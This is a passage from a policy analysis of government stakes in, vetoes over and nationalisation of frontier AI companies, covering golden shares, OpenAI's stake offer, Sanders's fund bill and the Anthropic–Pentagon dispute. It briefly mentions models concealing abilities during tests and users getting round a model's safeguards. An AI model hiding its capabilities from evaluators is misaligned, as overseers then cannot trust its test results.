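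Strong rights are risky because the holder decides how to use them. China wanted its seats partly to control news and online discussion. The US Steel charter covers prices and salaries as well as plants, and it names one politician. A golden share in an AI company would need to cover fewer decisions and bar the government from influencing the political content of a model's answers.

### What a golden share in an AI company would have to cover

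If the US government held one special share in a frontier AI company, with vetoes written into the charter as they are at US Steel, a workable list of vetoes might look like this.

| Decision that needs consent | What the company would submit | Who might judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that is substantially more capable than its last one | Full test results, and access to the model for government testers, 30 days ahead | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
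| Using such a model inside the company, for example to do AI research | The same, plus a list of the systems the model could reach | CAISI |
| Reducing, waiving or delaying agreed security for the model's weights | The security plan, audits and reports of break-ins | The National Security Agency |
| Selling the weights abroad or storing them there | The buyer, the location and the safeguards | The Commerce Department's export-control officials |
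| Selling control of the company or moving its models to another legal entity | The terms and the new owners | The Treasury |
| Changing any of these rules | The proposed wording | Government lawyers |

Publishing the weights would count as a release, and so would offering the model to customers through a website, because people can misuse a model without having a copy of it. The second line is there because a company could use a dangerous model internally for months before any customer saw it.

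Some of US Steel's clauses would work well for an AI company. Securing model weights is a continuing task, and a veto can normally block a company's actions but not require any. US Steel's charter gets around this by forbidding the company to cut or delay investments it has already promised. An AI company's charter could likewise forbid it to cut or delay agreed security measures, such as limits on how many employees can copy the weights. This would in effect oblige the company to carry out the measures, although the government would have to negotiate them in advance and could not easily add new ones after the first serious attack.

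A veto over the release of "substantially more capable" AI models would be much harder to write than the one in US Steel's charter. The steel charter names a plant and a date, and anyone can tell whether Granite City is still running, but people could disagree about whether a model is substantially more capable. The AI company's charter could set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training, but better methods would soon make that figure misleading. It could instead set a threshold for scores on particular tests, but the company might learn to stay just below it, and the tests would need regular replacement. The most practical solution may be to make the company notify the government of every new model and let officials choose which ones to examine.

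The penalty would need changing as well. A court can treat an unauthorised sale of a steel mill as void and give the mill back. If an AI company published a model's weights without consent, declaring the publication void wouldn't stop people from using the copies they had downloaded. The charter would therefore have to prevent the release, perhaps by requiring a government official's digital signature before the weights could leave the company's systems. A hosted model is easier to withdraw, but someone could do serious damage with it in the first few days.

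Approval rules differ on what happens if officials do not answer in time. US Steel's charter requires consent, so silence amounts to a refusal. OpenAI's blueprint would have let a developer go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. For an AI company, a reasonable compromise would let ordinary updates through after 30 days but hold back any model whose tests had shown a listed danger, such as substantial help with biological weapons. This would protect the company from delays at an understaffed office without letting the riskiest models through because of a backlog.

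Few people could use these vetoes well. For US Steel, Trump delegated his powers over the golden share to William Kimmitt, the Commerce Department's under secretary for international trade, and put a government lawyer on the board. Those choices suit a company whose disputes concern imports and plant closures, though neither job involves judging whether an AI model has concealed its abilities during a test. CAISI has staff who work on such questions, but it would need enough of them to examine several companies' models at once.

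CAISI also belongs to the Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares and stakes in other chipmakers. Those companies tend to do well when AI developers buy more chips. A Commerce Secretary who refused to release a major new model might therefore lower the value of the department's own investments. It would be safer to give the golden share to an agency with no such holdings and require that agency to publish its reasons, minus any secret details, whenever it rejected CAISI's advice.

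The government would also need a way to get the share. Nippon Steel accepted one because it could not buy US Steel without Trump's permission, and Intel's directors gave up stock while the government held grants the company wanted. A successful AI company with plenty of private investors might refuse, unless officials threatened its contracts or its access to chips. Intel's experience suggests that such threats can work and that shareholders may then sue the government.

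Congress could avoid that fight by requiring every leading developer to issue the same share. If the law exempted any of them, customers could switch to that one. But a Congress willing to pass such a law could instead require a licence for each dangerous model. That requirement would apply to new companies as soon as they built such a model, and it would give developers a clearer route of appeal. The golden share makes most sense as a stopgap, for a president who already has a company's agreement but cannot get Congress to pass a law.

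## Proposals for public shares in American AI companies

Unlike a golden share, which gives a government vetoes but no profits, the two main American plans of 2026 began as ways to share profits. OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" and reportedly offered the US government 5% of the company. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would put half of every large AI company into a public fund and use the shares' voting rights. Both plans could make the government a part-owner of OpenAI, but only Sanders's would give it much power to block the company's decisions.

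### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI proposed its fund in an April 2026 policy paper to give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in AI-driven growth. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*, the company would donate between 1% and 5% of its shares, at no cost to taxpayers, and had discussed the idea with White House officials for over a year. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) described the talks in early July as still at an early stage. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% too.

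President Trump had already suggested, on 5 June, that government shares in AI companies might amount to "a partnership with the American public", and had said officials would study the idea, according to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) said that Anthropic was not taking part.

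Sanders's bill quotes Anthropic as proposing a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned fund that holds shares for the public), partly to "shape the sector's behavior". A fund would need votes or vetoes to do that, since dividends alone would give it no say in company decisions.

OpenAI offered shares to the government while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour than a way to share the benefits of AI.

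The shares might go to households instead of the Treasury. Axios mentioned that they could be held in Trump accounts, the new government-backed savings accounts for children. The government would then have no stake to protect when it judged a model, but it would also gain no shareholder votes.

### What 5% of OpenAI could control

A 5% stake in OpenAI would give its holder almost no control, because ordinary shareholders do not choose the board. OpenAI is a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which holds a special class of shares called Class N. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which California chose not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring that October, describes the powers of the Class N shares.

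As long as the Foundation holds the Class N shares, only it can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, any other new shares that would vote on directors. Delaware's Attorney General secured the Foundation's exclusive power to appoint directors, according to Delaware News (2025).

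Ordinary shareholders' one power over the directors is to help remove them. Not For Private Gain, a group of OpenAI's critics that includes a former employee, explained in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that removal takes a two-thirds vote of shareholders, and that they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

If OpenAI had 100 ordinary shares, each with one vote, it would issue about 5.3 new ones to give the government 5%, since 5.3 is 5% of 105.3. The Foundation's holding would shrink from 26%, its level at the restructuring, to 24.7%. The other shareholders, including the government, would hold 75.3% and would need 66.7% to remove a director whom the Foundation supported. The government's 5% could decide a very close vote, but the Foundation would choose the removed director's replacement.

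In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Aguilar and Bracy (2026) pointed out that the OpenAI Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still control the board. Someone who wants to oversee OpenAI should therefore care more about the Class N shares than about the number of ordinary shares.

Besides making appointments, the Foundation has power over safety through its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee's chair cannot be a company director but can attend all the directors' meetings and receives the same safety information.

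The committee might not use these powers well. Not For Private Gain noted that all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time of the restructuring. It also doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees unless they had full-time staff.

California's Attorney General owns no shares in OpenAI but has better access to the company than a 5% shareholder would. Senior executives must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and some of the OpenAI Foundation's directors must be available twice a year. The office must also get 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or to any reduction in its power to appoint directors. The office can hire experts to review such a change and charge the Foundation for them. In principle, it could also take action if the Foundation's directors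 allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. The federal government could seek similar rights by contract, whether or not it owned shares.

If the federal government wanted a seat on OpenAI's board, it could ask the OpenAI Foundation to appoint a government nominee. It could also ask for a new class of share with the right to elect a director. The Foundation would have to approve the new class after notifying California.

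At Anthropic, too, a stake's value for oversight would depend on the type of share. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the company's filing to sell shares to the public creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale. A government that bought shares on the stock market would get only the rights attached to that class.

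### How the Sanders bill would take half

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. It would tax large AI companies in shares instead of money. Each company would have to create new shares until the Treasury held 50% of the total, and could not hand over half its existing shares instead.

A company with 100 shares would therefore issue 100 more, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, American Action Forum's critique of the bill. An investor's 10% stake would fall to 5%. The Treasury would receive new shares in every class in proportion to the existing ones, regardless of the company's charter, so a company could not give the government only shares with weak voting rights. A founder with 60% of the votes would drop to 30%.

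A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* calls its tax "one-time", but the bill would also require a company that later issued shares, including shares for employees, to give the Treasury an equal number. Buying back shares would not reduce what the company owed.

This would make raising money expensive. Suppose a company is worth $1,000 billion and has 200 shares, half of which the Treasury already owns. If the company sells ten new shares to investors, it must also give the Treasury ten for free. Investors would pay about $4.76 billion a share instead of $5 billion, because only ten of the 20 new shares would bring in money.

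The company would raise $47.6 billion from new investors. The Treasury's holding would grow in value by $23.8 billion, or 50 cents for every dollar raised, and the existing private shareholders would lose the same amount.

AI companies raise a great deal of money to pay for computing, so the rule might slow them down by making capital more expensive. Sanders would welcome some slowing. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, he said that Americans must be able to slow AI down. But raising the cost of capital is a crude way to do this, because it would also make safety research harder to fund and would not depend on how dangerous a particular model was.

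### Which companies would have to pay

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI, whether from data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or AI models. A model would count if training it took at least 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved. The government would therefore own a half share in both the big AI chipmakers and their customers.

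Sales are an odd way to choose which companies to oversee. A laboratory that trained a very powerful model but sold little would owe no shares, even though a robot maker with ordinary products could owe half of its shares. A company can also do its most dangerous work before it has any customers. A bill meant mainly to improve safety would have used the training threshold alone.

The Federal Trade Commission would order AI companies with other businesses to separate their AI work from everything else within 90 days. Google, for example, would have to split its AI business from its advertising business, even though it uses AI throughout its products. The separated AI company could not own shares in, lend to, form a joint venture with or share a director with a non-AI business.

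One advantage of separation for oversight is that the representatives Sanders proposes would sit on the board of the company that contained all of the AI work. By contrast, the Chinese state's director at ByteDance sits on the board of only one subsidiary.

The rules would also disrupt OpenAI's current structure. The Foundation is not an AI company, so it could no longer share directors with OpenAI, which would remove the overlap that Not For Private Gain raised concerns about. But the bill would also bar any entity engaged in another business from holding an AI company. Microsoft could not keep its OpenAI shares while it sold other software, and a literal reading might exclude many investment firms. Congress would need to rewrite that clause if it wanted AI companies to keep any outside investors.

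### What half the votes can do

With exactly half the votes, the government could block a resolution but could not pass one if every other shareholder voted against it. Many shareholders do not vote, however. If the holders of 80% of the private shares voted, the government would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%, and would win most ordinary votes. Some decisions, such as most mergers, need a majority of all outstanding shares, so the government would need the support of at least one other shareholder.

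OpenAI would be a harder case. Because the tax covers every class of share, the government would receive half of the Class N shares and the Foundation would keep the other half. Neither could then appoint a new director without the other's agreement. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay in office until shareholders elect their successors, so a deadlock would leave the existing directors in place. The bill requires the government to appoint as many directors as its shares entitle it to, but half the votes would not guarantee it any particular number while the Foundation held the other half.

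An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the government's votes. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from lists drawn up by the Speaker of the House.

The commission would have a chair, a vice-chair, a labour representative, a public safety or national security representative, and specialists in fund management, AI and privacy. No more than four members could belong to the same political party. Commissioners could not hold shares in the companies, and they could not work for any of them for five years after leaving the commission.

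The president could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same grounds that Congress set for the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. This wording may offer little protection, since Trump fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. The bill also doesn't stagger the seven commissioners' five-year terms. If all the terms started together, a president with a friendly Senate and House could replace most or all of the commissioners at once.

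The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them. A model that passed every safety test might still threaten many jobs, and a long delay for testing might endanger a weak company's solvency. Two commissions with different members could lawfully reach opposite decisions about the same model.

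### Directors who may put safety first

The bill addresses the fiduciary problem a government director would otherwise face. Comsat's presidential directors owed the same duties as the rest of its board, but the directors under Sanders's bill would have to advance the commission's goals. The bill would treat this as consistent with their duties even when it cost the company money, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The protection would also cover a vote by the whole board to delay a model in pursuit of those goals.

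This would help a director who wanted to hold back a profitable model for the public's sake. The risk that the model could help strangers build a weapon would be reason enough, and the director would not have to argue that releasing it would eventually hurt the company.

The rules on information are weaker. A director could see the company's records, but the bill does not specify which test results the director should pass to the commission or to a safety regulator. The commission would need that information to decide how to vote.

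The public would learn every quarter how the commission had voted. The bill also requires a yearly report on what commissioners do as members of company boards, but another clause bars company board members from being commissioners, so the report might have nobody to cover. The drafters probably meant the commission's representatives, and changing one word would fix the error. Even then, the report could not include confidential information that might affect a company's share price, which would exclude some of the most important safety disputes.

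### Where the yearly payments would come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% payout would be $350 billion a year, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. OpenAI's offer is much smaller. If OpenAI were worth $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion, and paying out 5% of that would give each person about $6 a year.

However, valuable shares do not necessarily produce cash, and companies without profits normally pay no dividends. The government would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion.

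The fund could raise cash by selling shares. The bill does not forbid sales, but it bars payouts that require them. If the fund sold 5% of its remaining holding every year, and the companies issued no new shares, its stake would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. The fund would lose its guaranteed power to block a resolution as soon as it sold any shares.

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, cited in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, pointed out that the funds in Norway and Alaska came from resources their governments already owned or controlled. An oil state such as Alaska can save its oil revenue and pay people out of the returns, but a fund of shares in fast-growing companies might have no income for years unless it pressed those companies to distribute money they wanted to spend.

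The payments would therefore conflict with oversight. A commission that had promised people $1,000 a year would want profits soon, and releasing models quickly is one way to get them. Congress could reduce this pressure by linking payments to the dividends the fund received, though people might then get nothing at first.

### What a delayed release would cost the Treasury

A stake would distort the government's judgement because the government would lose money when its decisions lowered the company's value. For example, if OpenAI were worth $852 billion and officials delayed a new model for three months, investors might expect some customers to leave. If the company's value then fell by 3%, shareholders would lose $25.6 billion in total, divided in proportion to their stakes.

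| Holder | Value of its interest | Loss from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury with 5% | $42.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation with 26% | $221.5 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Treasury with 50% | $426 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Treasury through corporation tax alone | About $226 billion | About $6.8 billion |

The last row estimates an interest that the government already has through federal corporation tax, which takes 21% of profits and leaves 79% for shareholders. If the company's value reflects all its future profits after tax, the government's future tax receipts are worth 21/79 of that value, or about $226 billion.

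This is probably too high, because companies use deductions and earn some of their profits abroad. If the effective rate were 10%, the tax interest would be worth about $95 billion and the delay would cost the Treasury $2.8 billion. Either way, the government's tax interest in OpenAI is already worth more than a 5% stake.

At the full tax rate, a 5% stake would raise the cost of the delay from $6.8 billion to $8.1 billion. A 50% stake would raise it to $19.6 billion, almost three times the cost without a stake. On these figures, OpenAI's offer would make an existing conflict of interest slightly worse, and Sanders's bill would make it much worse.

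The comparison understates one disadvantage of shareholding. If customers left OpenAI for Anthropic, the Treasury would eventually collect tax from Anthropic instead, but a public stake in OpenAI alone would not recover its value. A stake in every leading company would remove most of that difference. Losses on shares are also easier to see than lost tax.

The conflict would be strongest over rules for the whole industry. If a new testing law cut the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 3%, the fund would lose $210 billion and an annual 5% payout would fall by about $31 a person, which few voters would notice. A law that halved the companies' value would reduce each person's payout by more than $500 a year, and voters would certainly complain to members of Congress.

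The Foundation has a similar conflict of interest at OpenAI today. It can halt a release, but the delay in the table would cost it $6.6 billion, five times what a Treasury with a 5% stake would lose. It will also receive more shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that this incentive might bias it towards speed. California responded by forbidding the company's directors to consider profit when they make decisions about safety. A law could place the same duty on any official who reviews AI models and reports to a department that owns shares in AI companies.

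### Political misuse and bailouts

American Action Forum objects that a government would use its shares to pursue a political agenda. Companies might compete to have the best relationship with the White House rather than the best product. Other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation, so the government's influence could exceed its share of the votes. The government's stake in Intel gives this objection some support, since officials have pressed other companies to become Intel's customers.

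Supporters can reply that the White House already has this kind of power over AI companies. DeHaven noted that the government buys from them, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, and argued against ownership because a government with so many roles could not be neutral. But refusing the shares would not make the government neutral, because it would still have those other roles. A commission with members from both parties and a public voting record might be easier to hold to account than an official who phones a chief executive.

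That reply works only if the commission replaces some of the informal pressure, but the bill would not take away any of the president's existing powers. The bill also lacks a rule against interfering with AI models' output about politics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) fairly called the plan "an entirely new regulatory regime", and such a regime needs limits on its use as well as goals.

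Bailouts are another worry. Kimball (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the plan would give the government incentives to make sure the companies never failed. The bill bars the fund from using its money to rescue an AI company, but Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget, and agencies could help a struggling company with generous contracts.

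Sanders's office says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. Taxpayers would not have bought the shares, but once people came to rely on yearly payments from the fund, many would see a collapse in AI shares as their own loss.

A passive stake would avoid some of these problems, but so would a higher tax. A claim on 5% of a company's after-tax profits is worth about as much to the government as raising the company's tax rate from 21% to 25%. The tax increase would not require a commission, a valuation or voting rules. If the only aim is to share AI's profits, a small shareholding seems to add little.

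### Whether a common owner would slow the race

The competition objection may also contain an argument for public ownership. If one government owned part of every leading AI company, it would gain little when one of them took customers from another. American Action Forum warned that this could lead the companies to coordinate. It noted that American law generally bars one person from being a director of two competing companies, and that the representatives Sanders proposed would bring the same goals to different boards.

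Weaker competition normally hurts customers, but competition is also one reason AI companies might cut safety testing short. Suppose one company could gain $40 billion in value by releasing a model three months early, entirely at the expense of its main rival. A government that owned 5% of that company alone would gain $2 billion, but a government that owned 5% of both would gain nothing. If the rushed model then caused an accident that frightened customers away from AI generally, the government with shares in both would lose on both holdings. A shareholder in rival companies therefore has less reason to want any one of them to hurry.

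This argument has some force, but common ownership would weaken only some of the incentives to race. A common owner would still profit from faster releases that brought in new customers rather than taking them from a rival. Private shareholders would own the other half of each company, and many executives would still have most of their wealth in one company's shares. Chinese developers would remain outside the fund, so a president worried about China might want every American company to go faster.

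The bill would also bar the commission from using its votes in any way that coordinated the competitive conduct of rival companies, or had the effect of coordinating it. Coordinating rivals is the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. But a joint decision to test all new models for another three months might well break this rule, because it would affect when each company could compete for customers. American Action Forum makes nearly the opposite complaint, that nobody could enforce the rule when every representative had the same instructions.

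Congress could allow coordination on testing and security while forbidding it on prices and wages. The distinction would not always be clear, since delaying a cheap new model for testing also keeps prices up. A regulator could avoid most of this difficulty, without owning any shares, by ordering the same tests for every company, including those too small for the fund.

### Where the proposals stand after the midterms

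Neither plan was close to taking effect in early December 2026. OpenAI and the White House had not announced a deal over the 5% stake. Axios expected that a deal would probably need an act of Congress, because the administration took its Intel shares under the CHIPS Act and has no similar law for AI developers. Trump ordered a plan for a national sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but DeHaven noted that no fund existed and that an executive order could not create one.

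Sanders's bill, S. 4825, went to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists a single sponsor and no later action. Unless both houses pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to introduce it again.

Democrats won the November elections and will control both houses of the new Congress. That improves the bill's chances of a hearing and would let Democratic leaders draw up all the lists of possible commissioners. But Trump could veto the bill, and he has shown interest in AI companies' profits without endorsing a commission that could outvote their shareholders. The main AI bills before Congress in December would create regulators instead.

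A small stake seems more likely than a 50% one while Trump is president, and its terms would matter more than its size. At Intel, the government accepted terms that usually require it to vote with the board. If it took 5% of OpenAI on the same terms, it would get a share of the profits but no new way to delay a model's release.

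## Taking over an AI company or building a public one

A government that wholly owned an AI company could delay any of its models without winning a vote. It could take over an existing company or build a developer of its own. No government has yet taken over a frontier AI company, though in February 2026 the United States threatened to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms. Public developers exist, but they are far smaller than private ones.

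### The case for nationalising AI companies that fail

In their August 2026 essay *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the US government take over the two companies after a market crash. They argued that the founders of OpenAI, and later of Anthropic, feared what corporations such as Google would do with AI and promised to develop it for humanity, but that market incentives then turned both companies into the sort their founders had warned about.

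The next premise is that frontier AI companies may struggle to make a profit. A frontier model costs a great deal to train and is out of date within months, so its owner has little time to earn the money back. The best models perform similarly, which holds prices down, and Chinese and open-source developers, a few months behind, give similar models away. Investors might therefore decide that OpenAI and Anthropic were worth nothing as businesses, but Schneier and Sanders still thought the companies' staff and products too useful to lose.

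If the crash came, the government would split each company in two. Research and product development would go to public agencies similar to the national laboratories, under congressional oversight. The data centres would become utilities with local or regional owners. The public models would carry no advertising and be trained only on licensed data, and the laboratories would no longer duplicate each other's expensive training runs. The government would not bail out shareholders, and researchers would move to civil-service pay.

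The crash had not happened by December, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The financial premise also fits poorly with the conclusion. If rivals give away nearly the same models, the public would lose little when OpenAI closed, and somebody would buy its assets, as a commenter on Schneier's blog pointed out. The staff would be the main thing worth saving, but the plan would cut their pay. The laboratories could avoid this by employing scientists through contractors, as the Atomic Energy Commission did.

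Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee the laboratories more rigorously than venture capitalists have. They are probably right, but a crash would be a bad time to design the oversight, because officials would be busy trying to save jobs and keep the lenders that financed the data centres from failing.

### What a takeover would cost and what the law allows

The simplest legal route is to buy a company whose owners want to sell, or to take shares in a bankruptcy. The US Treasury took about 61% of General Motors in the company's 2009 bankruptcy and sold its last shares in 2013.

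If the owners refuse to sell, the government can take private property for public use, but the Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation", which courts normally set at market value. The Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that this requirement can cover trade secrets, so the government would probably have to pay for a company's training methods too. At a valuation of $852 billion, OpenAI alone would cost more than four years of the federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion a year. It might cost very little after a crash, but officials should not be able to cause the crash and then pay the lower price, because courts try to ignore any fall in value caused by the planned taking.

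The president would also need legal authority for the seizure. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because steelworkers were about to strike. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three, holding that such an order needed a basis in an act of Congress or the Constitution and that his had neither. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants to settle strikes and had decided against it.

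Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which later courts have often followed, that a president has the most power when Congress has authorised an action and the least when Congress has opposed it. When Congress has said nothing, the president's power is uncertain. Congress has passed no law for seizing AI companies but has not clearly rejected the idea, so a president's power to take one over would probably be uncertain.

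The Defense Production Act of 1950 once let the government requisition property. Truman's lawyers told the Court that the requisition procedure was too slow for the steel crisis, and Congress let the power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The surviving parts of the act are milder, such as one that lets the president require companies to prioritize government orders, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains. These parts need regular renewal. They lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended most of them only to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

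### The Department of War's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, tried to control Anthropic's models without owning any of the company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

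In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote the law on surveillance.

The two restrictions were only promises in a contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a copy it had delivered. The department and its cloud providers tested every new version before using it. The department could therefore see more of what the model was doing than Anthropic could.

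On 24 February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise the department would either label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, since the department was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

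It was doubtful whether the Act went that far. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the answer depended on what the government was demanding. An order to deliver an existing model ahead of other customers' orders looks much like the Act's traditional uses, but an order to train a new model with different behaviour does not. Some experts told AP that using the law this way would be unprecedented.

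Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the Defense Production Act threat. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

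Hegseth had relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, but she left the department free to choose another supplier. She also rejected a separate claim based on the 1952 steel ruling, because Anthropic had not shown that Trump clearly lacked the authority to give his order.

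A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The second law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. The majority held that good motives made no difference and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Henderson, dissenting, warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

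Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a reasonable argument for the government's side, that a company which keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product creates uncertainty for the people who rely on it. But the department could have dealt with that uncertainty by buying from another company. Anthropic had offered to help it switch, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

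The case is not over. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full appeals court would probably grant one. So far, the government has been able to threaten Anthropic with billions of dollars in lost revenue but not to make it drop the two restrictions. The officials were using their power to try to remove safety limits, so more state control over an AI company does not necessarily make it more careful.

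### Soft nationalisation

Some researchers expect governments to gain control over AI companies through many partial measures, a process they call soft nationalisation. The company stays privately owned but gradually starts to operate like a defence contractor. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, from June 2026, described how this might happen in the United States. Officials would begin by requiring reports and test results. Later they would want a say over who could use the riskiest models, and eventually they would direct some of the development themselves in secure facilities. They would consider an outright takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis struck.

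The article listed four events that could speed up the process: a model with an alarming new ability, a large training run that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. Even then, a government has good reasons to stop short of ownership, because a takeover would raise difficult questions about compensation, liability and intellectual property.

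The government had just informally directed a temporary limit on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, after Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials that users could get round the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify broad restrictions. Nobody had settled whether the developer, the cloud provider or the government should make such decisions.

Soft nationalisation seems to be an accurate description of what Washington is doing. Its weakness as a form of oversight is that nobody has to answer for it. An official who restricts a model under a licensing law has to follow a procedure, and the company can appeal. If the official gets the same result through a few phone calls, a court or Congress has much less to examine.

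### Whether a laboratory would survive a takeover

*Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written under the name jhallard by a former technical worker at a frontier laboratory, argues that an AI laboratory may not keep producing leading models if its researchers leave, whereas a steel mill still makes steel after its managers leave. There is no fixed recipe for a leading model, and much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of a few researchers. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and many of the most important researchers are already rich enough to leave whenever they like.

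The essay imagines a dispute between the government and Anthropic. The government obtains the company's current model, which falls behind within a year. It then forces the company to train a version that no longer refuses military requests. A few senior researchers resign, and the remaining staff work more slowly. Investors worry about political interference, so the company struggles to pay for the computing it has ordered. The government rescues it in return for board seats, and security clearances then divide the workforce. By the end, officials control a company that is no longer at the frontier.

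This is a thought experiment whose main real example is Meta, which hired star researchers at enormous salaries but didn't regain its place among the leading AI companies. That suggests good teams are hard to assemble, but it doesn't show that an existing team would break up under public ownership, and researchers who believed in a public laboratory's purpose might stay. Still, China's leaders seem to take the danger of a breakup seriously. The Cairo Review argued that Beijing could compel its AI companies far more easily than Washington could, yet prefers to steer them, partly because a takeover might drive away researchers and slow their work.

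The importance of losing staff depends on the purpose of the takeover. Losing them could be ruinous if the government wants to win a race. If it wants to hold back a dangerous model, slower work is not in itself a failure, though the people who left might build the same thing for a rival. An overseer would most need the alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, but in jhallard's scenario they are the first to resign.

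The staff may also lose their leverage. The laboratories are trying to automate their own research, and jhallard accepts that a company run by 15 executives with automated research would be much easier to control than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable people. A government that wanted control might then only have to wait until the research was automated. AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, so automated research is no longer a remote possibility.

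### Public models and public computers

A government that built its own laboratory could avoid compensation claims and hostile staff. Schneier and Sanders say Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories.

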